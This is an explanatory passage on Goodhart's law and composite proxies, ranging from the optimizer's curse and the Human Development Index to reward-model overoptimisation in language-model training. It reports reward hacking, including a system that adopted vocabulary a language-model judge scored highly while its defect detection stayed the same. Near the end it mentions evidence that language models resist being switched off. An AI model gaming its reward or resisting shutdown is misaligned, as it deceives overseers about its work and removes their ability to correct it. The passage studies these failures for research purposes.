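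In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the true value is exponentially distributed and the error is heavy-tailed, with the largest errors attached to the lowest true values. Raising the cut-off for selection then drives the average true value towards zero, its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong", whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the word for any negative correlation. The average falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. If the density of the error falls as 1/x³, doubling the cut-off divides the average true value by 4, and if it falls as 1/x⁴, by 8. How error and value are linked matters more here than the relative thickness of their tails. Maier and colleagues read the earlier results as suggesting that relative thickness is the main factor in whether optimisation helps, which is true when the errors are independent of the true value.

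### Evidence from reward models

Language-model developers often train against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they penalise the trained model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. A model could behave normally almost all the time but produce an answer scoring above t with a small probability c/t. As t increases, these answers become rarer and the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the model's average reward stays about c above the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

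They then looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, the rewards looked normal under one reward model and were ambiguous under the other. A search for adversarial strings found some with higher rewards, but the chat model was so unlikely to write them that using the best one even 1% of the time would require 13 nats of divergence. This would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. The tests cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, so a heavy tail could still exist.

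Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes answers worse, which should not happen if errors are thin-tailed and independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make an answer bad. They mention that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

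A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent ratings to make extreme errors rarer, but doubted that ratings are ever independent. Even if they are, averaging helps little when errors follow a power law, because one huge error can still dominate the average. If a single rating has an error above x with probability 1/x², averaging three ratings only cuts the frequency of very large errors to about a third. The median of the three works much better, because it is far too high only if at least two ratings are. It reduces the chance of an error above 10 from 1% to 0.03%.

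### How error pushes a budget into a corner

Random error also affects how an optimiser divides a budget. Suppose a school estimates how many points an extra hour would add in each of ten subjects. The true figure is 10 for every subject, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Without error, every division of the hours would have the same estimated total, but the errors make one subject look best, so a school that maximises the estimated total gives that subject every hour.

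The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 points on average. If the school puts all of its 100 hours into that subject, it expects about 1,154 points and gets 1,000. An even split would also have earned 1,000, so the error alone doesn't lower the school's score. It does harm when the proxy also has the wrong shape. If the true objective is the sum of the square roots of the hours, the even split is worth 31.6 and putting every hour into one subject is worth only 10. New estimates with fresh errors would also favour a different subject nine times out of ten, so the school would keep moving all its hours from one subject to another.

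James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof, which works for any unbiased estimates:

1. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one with the highest true value.
2. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does.
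3. Luck plays no part in which option is B, so B's estimate is correct on average. A's estimate is therefore correct or too high on average.

The bias grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five, so adding components to a proxy gives the optimiser more chances to find an overestimated one. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter on investing, describes how a portfolio optimiser puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, and how adding more kinds of asset usually makes this worse. The chapter nevertheless calls it a fallacy that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to such errors. Dividing money wrongly between assets does little harm if they are close substitutes.

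Real differences between the options reduce the bias. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours equals the standard deviation of the errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. When the gap is twice as large, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

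Errors that the options share do less harm. If a lenient examiner adds five marks in every subject, the comparison between subjects stays the same. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that, for language models, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, however inaccurate its numbers are.

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the school expects a subject to return about 10 points an hour, give or take 1. It estimates 12 for music with an error of 3, and 11 for science with an error of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are 10.2 for music and 10.8 for science, so science overtakes music. If the priors are right, the school will no longer be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those priors. The remedy also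 does not restore balance between subjects, because a maximiser of a linear sum would still give science every hour.

### When one component is noisier than another

Composite proxies have a further problem when some components are harder to measure than others. Suppose a university values two unrelated skills equally, and each has a standard deviation of 1 among applicants. Its test for skill A is exact, but its test for skill B has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. All the distributions are normal. The table shows the average skills of applicants whose total score is three standard deviations above the mean, under three ways of adding the test scores.

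| How the university combines the scores | Skill A | Skill B | Sum of both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the raw scores | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Divides each score by its standard deviation, then adds | 2.12 | 0.67 | 2.79 |
| Gives B's score a tenth of the weight of A's | 2.86 | 0.29 | 3.15 |

Adding the raw scores treats the two skills equally but selects mostly for luck in test B. Putting the scores on a common scale reduces the selection for luck but favours the skill with the accurate test. The weights in the last row are the best possible for raising the sum of the two skills, and they select almost entirely for skill A.

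The imbalance is a sensible response to poor measurement if the university cares only about the sum, but it is harmful if applicants need a reasonable amount of both skills. In that case, measuring B more accurately would help more than any change in the weights.

### Hidden common causes

Two components often move together because both depend on something else. Suppose a pupil's reading and history scores each equal the pupil's vocabulary plus an unrelated factor. Vocabulary has a variance of 1 and each unrelated factor a variance of 0.25, so the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. A pupil who is 2 points above average in reading will be about 1.6 points above average in history. A school could reasonably use the reading score to judge both.

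Suppose the school now raises reading scores by 2 points by drilling pupils in the format of the reading test. Their history knowledge does not change, because the drill has not changed anyone's vocabulary. The reading score was a good sign of history knowledge only while vocabulary caused most of the differences in reading scores. The proxy would stop working even if the drill took no time from history lessons. If it did take time, history knowledge would fall.

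A weaker correlation is not always harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains the general test-taking skills that help pupils in two different tests. Scores on the two tests will probably become less correlated, but pupils may be no worse off. In the vocabulary example, a school that brought every pupil up to the same high level would raise both scores and reduce their correlation to zero.

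Causal diagrams make these mistakes easier to find. An analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, then checks which paths an intervention would act through. Mateusz and a colleague at Convergence Analysis, a research group, use three main variables: the intervention, the target and the measure. The measure is reliable when the intervention affects it only through the target. With a composite objective there are several targets, and the drill has an arrow to the reading score that bypasses all of them.

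The errors of structure, function and randomness correspond to the steps in building such a diagram. People can draw the wrong arrows, as may have happened in Alzheimer's research. If amyloid plaques in the brain are only a symptom of the disease, drugs that remove them won't necessarily help patients. People can also draw the right arrows but misjudge the effect along one of them. Doctors once advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but the immune system needs that exposure to develop a tolerance to safe foods. Finally, they can misjudge the randomness. A safety agency that expects accidents to be thin-tailed when they are heavy-tailed will be unprepared for the worst ones.

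For each kind of error, Mateusz distinguishes three reasons the diagram might be wrong. It may have been wrong from the beginning, the world may have changed since, or the intervention may have changed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the last is a builder who uses measured wind speeds to plan wind farms. If the builder puts up enough turbines, they slow the wind, and the original measurements no longer apply.

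In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures, including a hidden common cause, and apply them to machine learning. They conclude that a model trained without regard to the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy that conflicts with its true goal.

Mateusz makes the stronger claim that every Goodhart problem not due to limits on computation comes from misunderstanding causes. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, think an intervention can break a relationship even when the person intervening understands it perfectly. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone who understood all the effects and cared about the true objective would choose a different intervention. But a head teacher whose salary depends on reading scores may go ahead with the drill despite knowing exactly what it does to history.

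### Unfamiliar conditions

A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may fail outside them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Measured speed predicts storm damage well up to that point, but beyond it the wind and the damage can be much greater than the reading indicates.

Suppose a health insurer rewards customers for reducing the sum of their weight, resting pulse and blood pressure. Among its current customers, lower values of all three usually go with better health. But very low values can be signs of illness, and customers can lower their weight by starving themselves. Each of the three measures would fail as a proxy on its own, without having to compete with the others for a budget.

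A shared budget makes an optimiser more likely to reach such conditions. If an organisation spreads 100 hours evenly over ten components, each gets 10. If a linear proxy leads it to put all the hours into one component, the other nine get none. One hundred hours is probably far more than anyone has observed for that component, so the organisation has to guess what effect they will have.

Optimisation can also create the unfamiliar conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The proxy is the user's satisfaction in a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly generated versions of the system, the proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi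 and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a proxy can correlate strongly with the true objective overall and still favour a version that scores far below the best.

### Gaming

People can also raise a score without improving the component it measures. Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide among reading, mathematics and science, and each hour of teaching adds 1 point to that subject's score. An hour of practising tricks for the reading test adds 3 points but teaches nothing. A school that maximises the sum of the three scores spends all 100 hours on tricks. Its total rises by 300 points, but its pupils learn none of the three subjects.

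A proxy with only a reading score would be just as easy to game. Adding other components widens the loss, because a loophole in one score draws effort away from all the others. It also creates more places for a loophole. If each score independently has a 10% chance of containing one, a proxy with ten scores has a 65% chance of containing at least one.

Wahi reports a small example in which a language model judged the explanations given by a working AI system that looked for defects. After an automated change to the system's instructions, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored more highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

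Others can exploit a proxy even if they have no control over the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who know how a regulator will choose and who select the candidates beforehand. For example, a publisher might know that a school board will buy the textbook with the highest total for accuracy, clarity and design, and submit only those of its profitable books that the board is likely to overrate. Even if the board applies its formula honestly, it may choose a book that is profitable for the publisher but wins mainly because its scores are too high. The theorems about independent error don't apply here, because the publisher chose which books to submit based on their likely errors.

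Incentives can also lead people to produce the thing the regulator wanted to remove. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### Telling the causes apart

All these failures can look alike at first, because the proxy keeps rising while people become unhappy with the results. Past correlations cannot show which cause is at work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

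Measuring the same component again in a different way distinguishes real gains from false ones. Suppose a school's reading score has risen by 10 points. If pupils do equally well on an unannounced test in a new format, the improvement is real, and any fall in music probably reflects a trade-off between the two subjects. If most of the gain disappears, it came from luck or gaming. A fresh test in the old format helps to show which, because a gain from coaching in that format would persist but a lucky one would not. That test also needs a different examiner, because a repeated error, such as an examiner's preference for neat handwriting, would persist too.

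Changing the budget tests for imbalance. In the quarter disc of the earlier examples, the true value began to fall once the school could raise reading only by giving up music. With a larger budget, the fall would begin at a higher level of reading. If unfamiliar conditions cause the fall instead, it begins at the same level of reading whatever the budget. A larger budget alone may not improve a neglected component, because an optimiser that gives it no weight will spend the extra hours elsewhere. The tester has to hold the measured component fixed and spend the extra hours on the others.

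To detect a hidden common cause, the tester can raise one component directly in some randomly chosen schools and give those schools extra hours for the work. The other components should rise too if the first one helps them, and stay the same if only a common cause linked them. If they stay the same when the school gets extra hours but fall when it has to find the hours within its existing budget, the components are also competing for those hours.

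Several causes may be present at once, so a positive test for one doesn't rule out the others. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause | What an observer would see | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imbalance from a shared budget | The measured components really improve, while omitted or underweighted ones fall, possibly to their floors | Raise a measured component with and without extra budget; the others fall only without it |
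| Random error | The winner disappoints, but neglected components stay near their ordinary levels; under a linear proxy, the favoured component changes with each new set of estimates | Measure the winner again with an independent error; the score falls back towards the average |
| Hidden common cause | Components that used to move together stop doing so after someone changes one of them directly | Raise one component in randomly chosen cases, with extra budget; the others stay where they were |
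| Unfamiliar conditions | The proxy works within the range of past experience and fails beyond it | Change the budget; the failure still begins at the same level of the component |
| Gaming | A score rises quickly, but the component behind it does not improve | Measure the same component in an unannounced, different way; the gain disappears there but remains in the old test |

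## Ways of combining components that keep them in balance

A designer who wants balance can combine the scores in some way other than adding them. Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide among reading, mathematics and music, and an hour of teaching adds 1 point to the reading score, 0.8 to mathematics or 0.5 to music. The true objective is the sum of the square roots of the three scores. The table shows the scores that result from maximising this objective and each of four possible proxies.

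| What the school maximises | Formula | Reading | Mathematics | Music | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ | 43.5 | 27.8 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁x₂x₃)^(1/3) | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Minimum | lowest of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 14.6 |
| Thresholds with a penalty | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 × (total shortfall below 20) | 35 | 20 | 20 | 14.9 |

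The arithmetic mean is linear, so maximising it puts all the hours into reading, the subject where a point takes the fewest hours. Maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which gives each subject a third of the hours, however many hours a point takes. Maximising the minimum equalises the scores, so music gets 47 hours. Under the last rule, the school loses 2 points for every point by which a subject falls short of 20, so it spends 85 hours bringing every subject up to 20 and the other 15 on reading.

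The last three proxies all come within about 4% of the best true value. For this objective, choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the plain sum. But if the true objective were the plain sum, they would lose between 23% and 29% of it.

### How the balanced rules fail

The geometric mean depends on where each score has its zero. Scoring music out of 1,000 instead of 100 wouldn't change the best division of hours, because it multiplies every possible result by the same amount. But if every school gets 10 points in music before teaching any, the best division gives music 20 hours instead of 33. With 25 free points or more, music gets no hours at all, because hours spent on other subjects raise the mean more. If two subjects score zero, improving only one of them leaves the geometric mean at zero, so an optimiser that works in small steps has no gradient to follow.

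The minimum tends to follow the noisiest score. Suppose all three subjects have a true score of 50, and the tests have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 in reading and mathematics and 10 in music. Music then has the lowest measured score 48% of the time, and each of the others 26% of the time. The average minimum is 45.7, but it would be 49.2 if the music test were as accurate as the other two. When the lowest score is below 45, the cause is almost always random error in the music test, so a school that responds by moving hours into music is correcting a weakness that does not exist.

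A component that is very hard to raise can also take up most of the budget. If raising the music score by one point took 20 hours instead of 2, maximising the minimum would put 90 of the 100 hours into music and leave all three scores at 4.5.

Thresholds fail if the penalty for falling short is too small. An hour of music adds half a point and removes half a point of shortfall, so with a penalty of k per missing point, that hour is worth 0.5 + 0.5k. An hour of reading above the threshold is worth 1. Hours therefore go to music only if k is above 1. With k = 0.5, the scores are 75, 20 and 0.

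Thresholds also fail if the designer sets them too high. With a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 50, the school can't bring every subject up to the threshold, so it reduces the shortfalls that are easiest to reduce. Reading reaches 50 and mathematics reaches 40, but music, the subject most in need of protection, gets nothing. A lower threshold would have protected it.

### The Human Development Index

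The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Governments watch their position in it closely. In 2010, UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three components with the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report.

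In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, on the blog of New York University's Development Research Institute, Francisco Rodríguez of the Human Development Report Office explains why the Human Development Index (HDI) switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Under the old formula, the value of improving one dimension did not depend on how much of it a country already had, whereas under the new one, improvements count for more where a country has less. For example, component scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.6, but their geometric mean is only 0.55.

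The economist Martin Ravallion accepted this aim but objected to the result. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra yearly income per person would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, the amount was $0.51, so the new index would have risen if Zimbabwe had gained 52 cents per person and lost a year of life expectancy. For the richest countries, the amount was about $9,000. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed only by a factor of 460.

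The formula shows where such figures come from. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the current ranges for converting each component to a score between 0 and 1: 20 to 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 to $75,000 for income, which enters as a logarithm. With these ranges, the geometric mean values a year of life at

y × log(y/100) / (L − 20)

where y is income per person and L is life expectancy. The arithmetic mean values it at about 10% of income in every country.

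| Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 60 | $20 | $3.47 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,090 | $5,180 |

As income approaches the bottom of its range, log(y/100) approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was only just above the level that counted as zero. Lowering that level from $100 to $50 would double the poorer country's figure in the table, to $6.93. The choice of minimum values therefore affects the trade-offs considerably, though UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) still describe these values as "the natural zeros".

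Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The index adopted new ranges at the same time, but these alone would not have had this effect. Different ranges could have made the index less sensitive to the switch.

Ravallion's criticism is partly of the balancing that UNDP wanted, which gives a country with almost no income a great deal of credit for a little more income and, by comparison, less for longer life. Anand objects that a gain in life expectancy now adds more to the index in a rich, educated country than in a poor one. Rodríguez argued that people should judge the method by its principles, not by which region it makes look better or worse. In a reply published as NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agreed that the old index's treatment of the components as perfect substitutes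 was dubious, but pointed out that the new formula sharply lowered the scores of many African countries.

With the data held fixed, the two versions rank countries almost identically (the rank correlation is 0.999), so a reader who only wants to know which countries are ahead can ignore the choice of formula. The choice still matters to a government that picks policies to raise its score, because those policies depend on the trade-offs, which changed by a factor of almost six for the poorer country in the table.

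### Making a sum of rewards mean "all of these"

Training a language model on several rewards raises the same problem. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed transforming each reward so that their sum measures how likely an answer is to be good in every respect.

Their method applies to reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the difference between two answers' rewards gives the odds that people prefer one to the other. The transformation has three steps:

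1. For each property, such as helpfulness, choose a reference answer to the same question. An answer counts as good if people would prefer it to the reference.
2. The probability that an answer is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its reward, r_ref is the reference's reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. Use the logarithm of this probability, log σ(r − r_ref), in place of the reward, and add up the results for all the properties.

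Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements of a given answer are independent, the sum is the log probability that the answer is good in every respect. Maximising the sum also maximises the geometric mean of the probabilities, which have a natural zero.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second answer's high score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other. The chance of being good on both is 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other, or 1.8 times as high, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer.

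The transformation also gives the reward diminishing returns. With a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, training on the raw reward favours an answer with a 99.9% chance of being good over one with a 99% chance by a factor of ten. Training on the transformed reward favours it by a factor of only 1.01. This matters because a reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart.

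Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using two reward models with 220 million parameters each. They counted an answer as a success if a larger evaluation model, not used in training, scored it above the untrained model's median on both properties. The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every level of optimisation pressure, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Its answers tended to score similarly on the two properties, while the raw sum's answers often scored high on one and low on the other. The advantage under light pressure, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, suggests that balance itself accounted for part of the gain.

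The choice of reference replaces the choice of weights. With a low reference for helpfulness, answers soon count as helpful enough, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues set the references at the untrained model's median for best-of-n sampling and raised the helpfulness reference for reinforcement learning, but they say these choices were probably not optimal. When they tested the transformation on helpfulness alone, with the reference fixed at zero for every question, it did worse than the raw reward.

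The balancing effect also fades when an answer is far below both references. When z is very negative, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so the transformed sum is almost the same as the raw one. For example, an answer 6 points below each reference gets a total of −12.0, and an answer 10 points below one reference and 2 below the other gets −12.1.

A stricter rule that gives credit only for meeting every goal can provide no training signal. In the earlier model of an easy and a hard action, each action has a 10% chance of earning both rewards. Rewarding only that outcome would not favour the hard action, even though it is correct 91% of the time and the easy one only 10%. Counting brevity only when the answer is correct avoids this problem because a correct long answer still gets some credit.

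Developers still bound and reshape rewards to counter reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes both methods among current remedies.

### Stopping each component at a measured limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) aimed instead to find the point where each reward stops being useful and hold the reward there. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true objective.

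The method works as follows:

1. Train the model on each reward separately and record how the true objective changes. In both cases it rose and then fell.
2. Fit a surface to the results and find the pair of reward levels where the predicted true objective is highest. These levels are the limits.
3. Train a new model to stay as close as possible to the original while bringing each reward to its limit.
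4. During this training, keep raising the weight on any reward that is below its limit and lowering the weight on any that is above it, making the weight negative if necessary.

This amounts to a threshold rule in which the penalties adjust automatically. In the school example, music got no hours with a penalty of 0.5. If the penalty kept rising while music was below its threshold, it would soon pass 1 and music would get the hours it needed.

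Moskovitz and colleagues found that this method did better than a fixed weighted sum, even though they used as many preliminary runs to choose the weights as to find the limits. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A version that maximised the weighted sum but capped each reward at its limit did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

The limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low or 10% too high gave worse results. Using the limits found for each reward separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards were correlated and the best level of one depended on the other. A designer therefore can't find a component's limit once and reuse it in a different combination.

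The limits also apply to averages across many answers, so a model could satisfy both by writing some answers that match only the wording and others that match only the intent. Wang and colleagues' transformation discourages this because it scores each answer separately.

Finding the limits requires measuring the true objective at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work with a version that searches for the limits during a single training run, but it still needs those measurements. They tested only two components and a small range of limits, and called for experiments with more components and a wider range.

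Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the method with their own in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a single reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true objective. The comparison exposed a further weakness, because the true objective continued to change even though the constraint kept the proxy close to its limit.

This can happen because many outcomes share the same proxy score. In the quarter disc of the earlier examples, holding reading at 1 still lets music range from 0 to 1, so the true value can range from 1 to 2. The test had only one reward, so it does not show how well the method balances several, but it does show that quality can change while the score is held fixed.

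### Changing the proxy over time

A designer can also use a simple proxy and replace it as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can give the robot a new proxy, or switch it off, at regular intervals. They show that this helps little if the robot can waste resources. The robot could destroy a large amount of a component the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it measures, before the person could react. The only choice that is safe in the worst case is therefore to switch the robot off at once.

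If the robot wastes no resources, the proxy should include the components with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value added per unit of resources used. Small improvements in such a proxy also improve the true objective, because what the robot gives up is worth less than what it gains. The person has to update the proxy before the robot goes so far that this is no longer true.

To reach the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine updating with a robot that can hold components constant. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive components, and the robot leaves the others exactly as they are. Their recommendation system shows how this works. Because the budget limits the sum of the squares, a component's sensitivity is highest where its level is lowest. Suppose the robot maximises each proxy fully before receiving the next:

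| Components in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

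Each proxy covers only two components, but together they lead to the best possible outcome. With a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement quality, the robot would have ended at 14.1. If it had also held diversity and well-being at 6, it would have reached 19.5, so most of the benefit in this example comes from protecting the omitted components.

Neth replies that the scheme requires the measurements that the proxy was meant to make unnecessary. Different components need to be in the proxy at different times, so the designers must be able to measure all of them. In the table, they need to measure community well-being at the second and fourth steps, although it is the hardest of the four to measure. They must also know each component's sensitivity, which depends on the true objective. The robot also has to hold the remaining components constant, which is hard to do or check without measuring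 them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and unknown set of components unchanged is difficult.

Neth's objection does not rule out spending resources on better measurement. On Neth's account, finding and maximising the true objective is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices no more value than the ideal proxy loss. For the recommendation system, that loss is 5.9 out of 20, so the designers should be willing to give up more than a quarter of the best achievable value to avoid relying on the fixed proxy. However, they would need some idea of the true objective to calculate the loss.

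Neth's weaker proposal, "chill optimization", is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. But the decline can be hard to notice. In the recommendation system, the true value barely changes just past its peak, even though diversity and well-being are already falling.

The effects of optimisation may also be delayed, and a fall in the true value may have some other cause. If a natural disaster makes everyone worse off, stopping a useful programme would add to the harm. When the optimiser is an AI system, the proposal assumes that it will allow people to switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist being switched off, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play. Neth argues that this problem is still probably easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every situation.

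### Failures that no formula can repair

A balanced rule can limit the damage from a false score, even though it doesn't reveal that the score is false. In the earlier example, a school could raise its reading score by 3 points an hour with tricks that teach nothing, and it spent all 100 hours on them when it maximised the plain sum. Under the geometric mean, it spends 33 hours on tricks and the other 67 on mathematics and music. Under the minimum, it spends only 9 hours on tricks, and mathematics and music improve because the reading score now takes less time to raise. Pupils learn no reading in any of these cases.

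Combining several measurements of the same thing helps only if their errors differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared the average of the five rewards, the lowest reward, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the true objective did not decline when they used the lowest reward or the penalised average, even if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With that many wrong labels, it did decline when they used the plain average, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

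In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Dai and colleagues later tested similar rules with four reward models and found that the true objective still fell in most cases. They suggest that all the models overestimate the same unfamiliar answers, so even the lowest reward is too high.

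An omitted component is a blind spot that every measurement shares. Neth makes this point about using a set of proxies and trying to do well on all of them, since the whole set can still miss something that nobody can measure. If the school leaves music out of its formula, the rules give these results:

| Rule, with music omitted | Reading | Mathematics | Music | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
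| Arithmetic mean | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 40 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Minimum | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Thresholds of 20 with a penalty | 75 | 20 | 0 | 13.1 |

The balanced rules still help, but only to balance reading and mathematics. Music gets no time under any of them, because taking an hour from music can always raise the proxy a little.

A rule that stops giving credit once a score reaches a limit removes this incentive. If the school only has to reach 20 points in reading and 20 in mathematics, it needs 45 hours and gains nothing by either taking the other 55 from music or leaving them there. Whether music survives depends on something outside the scores, such as a rule against changing the timetable more than necessary, or a head teacher who cares about music.
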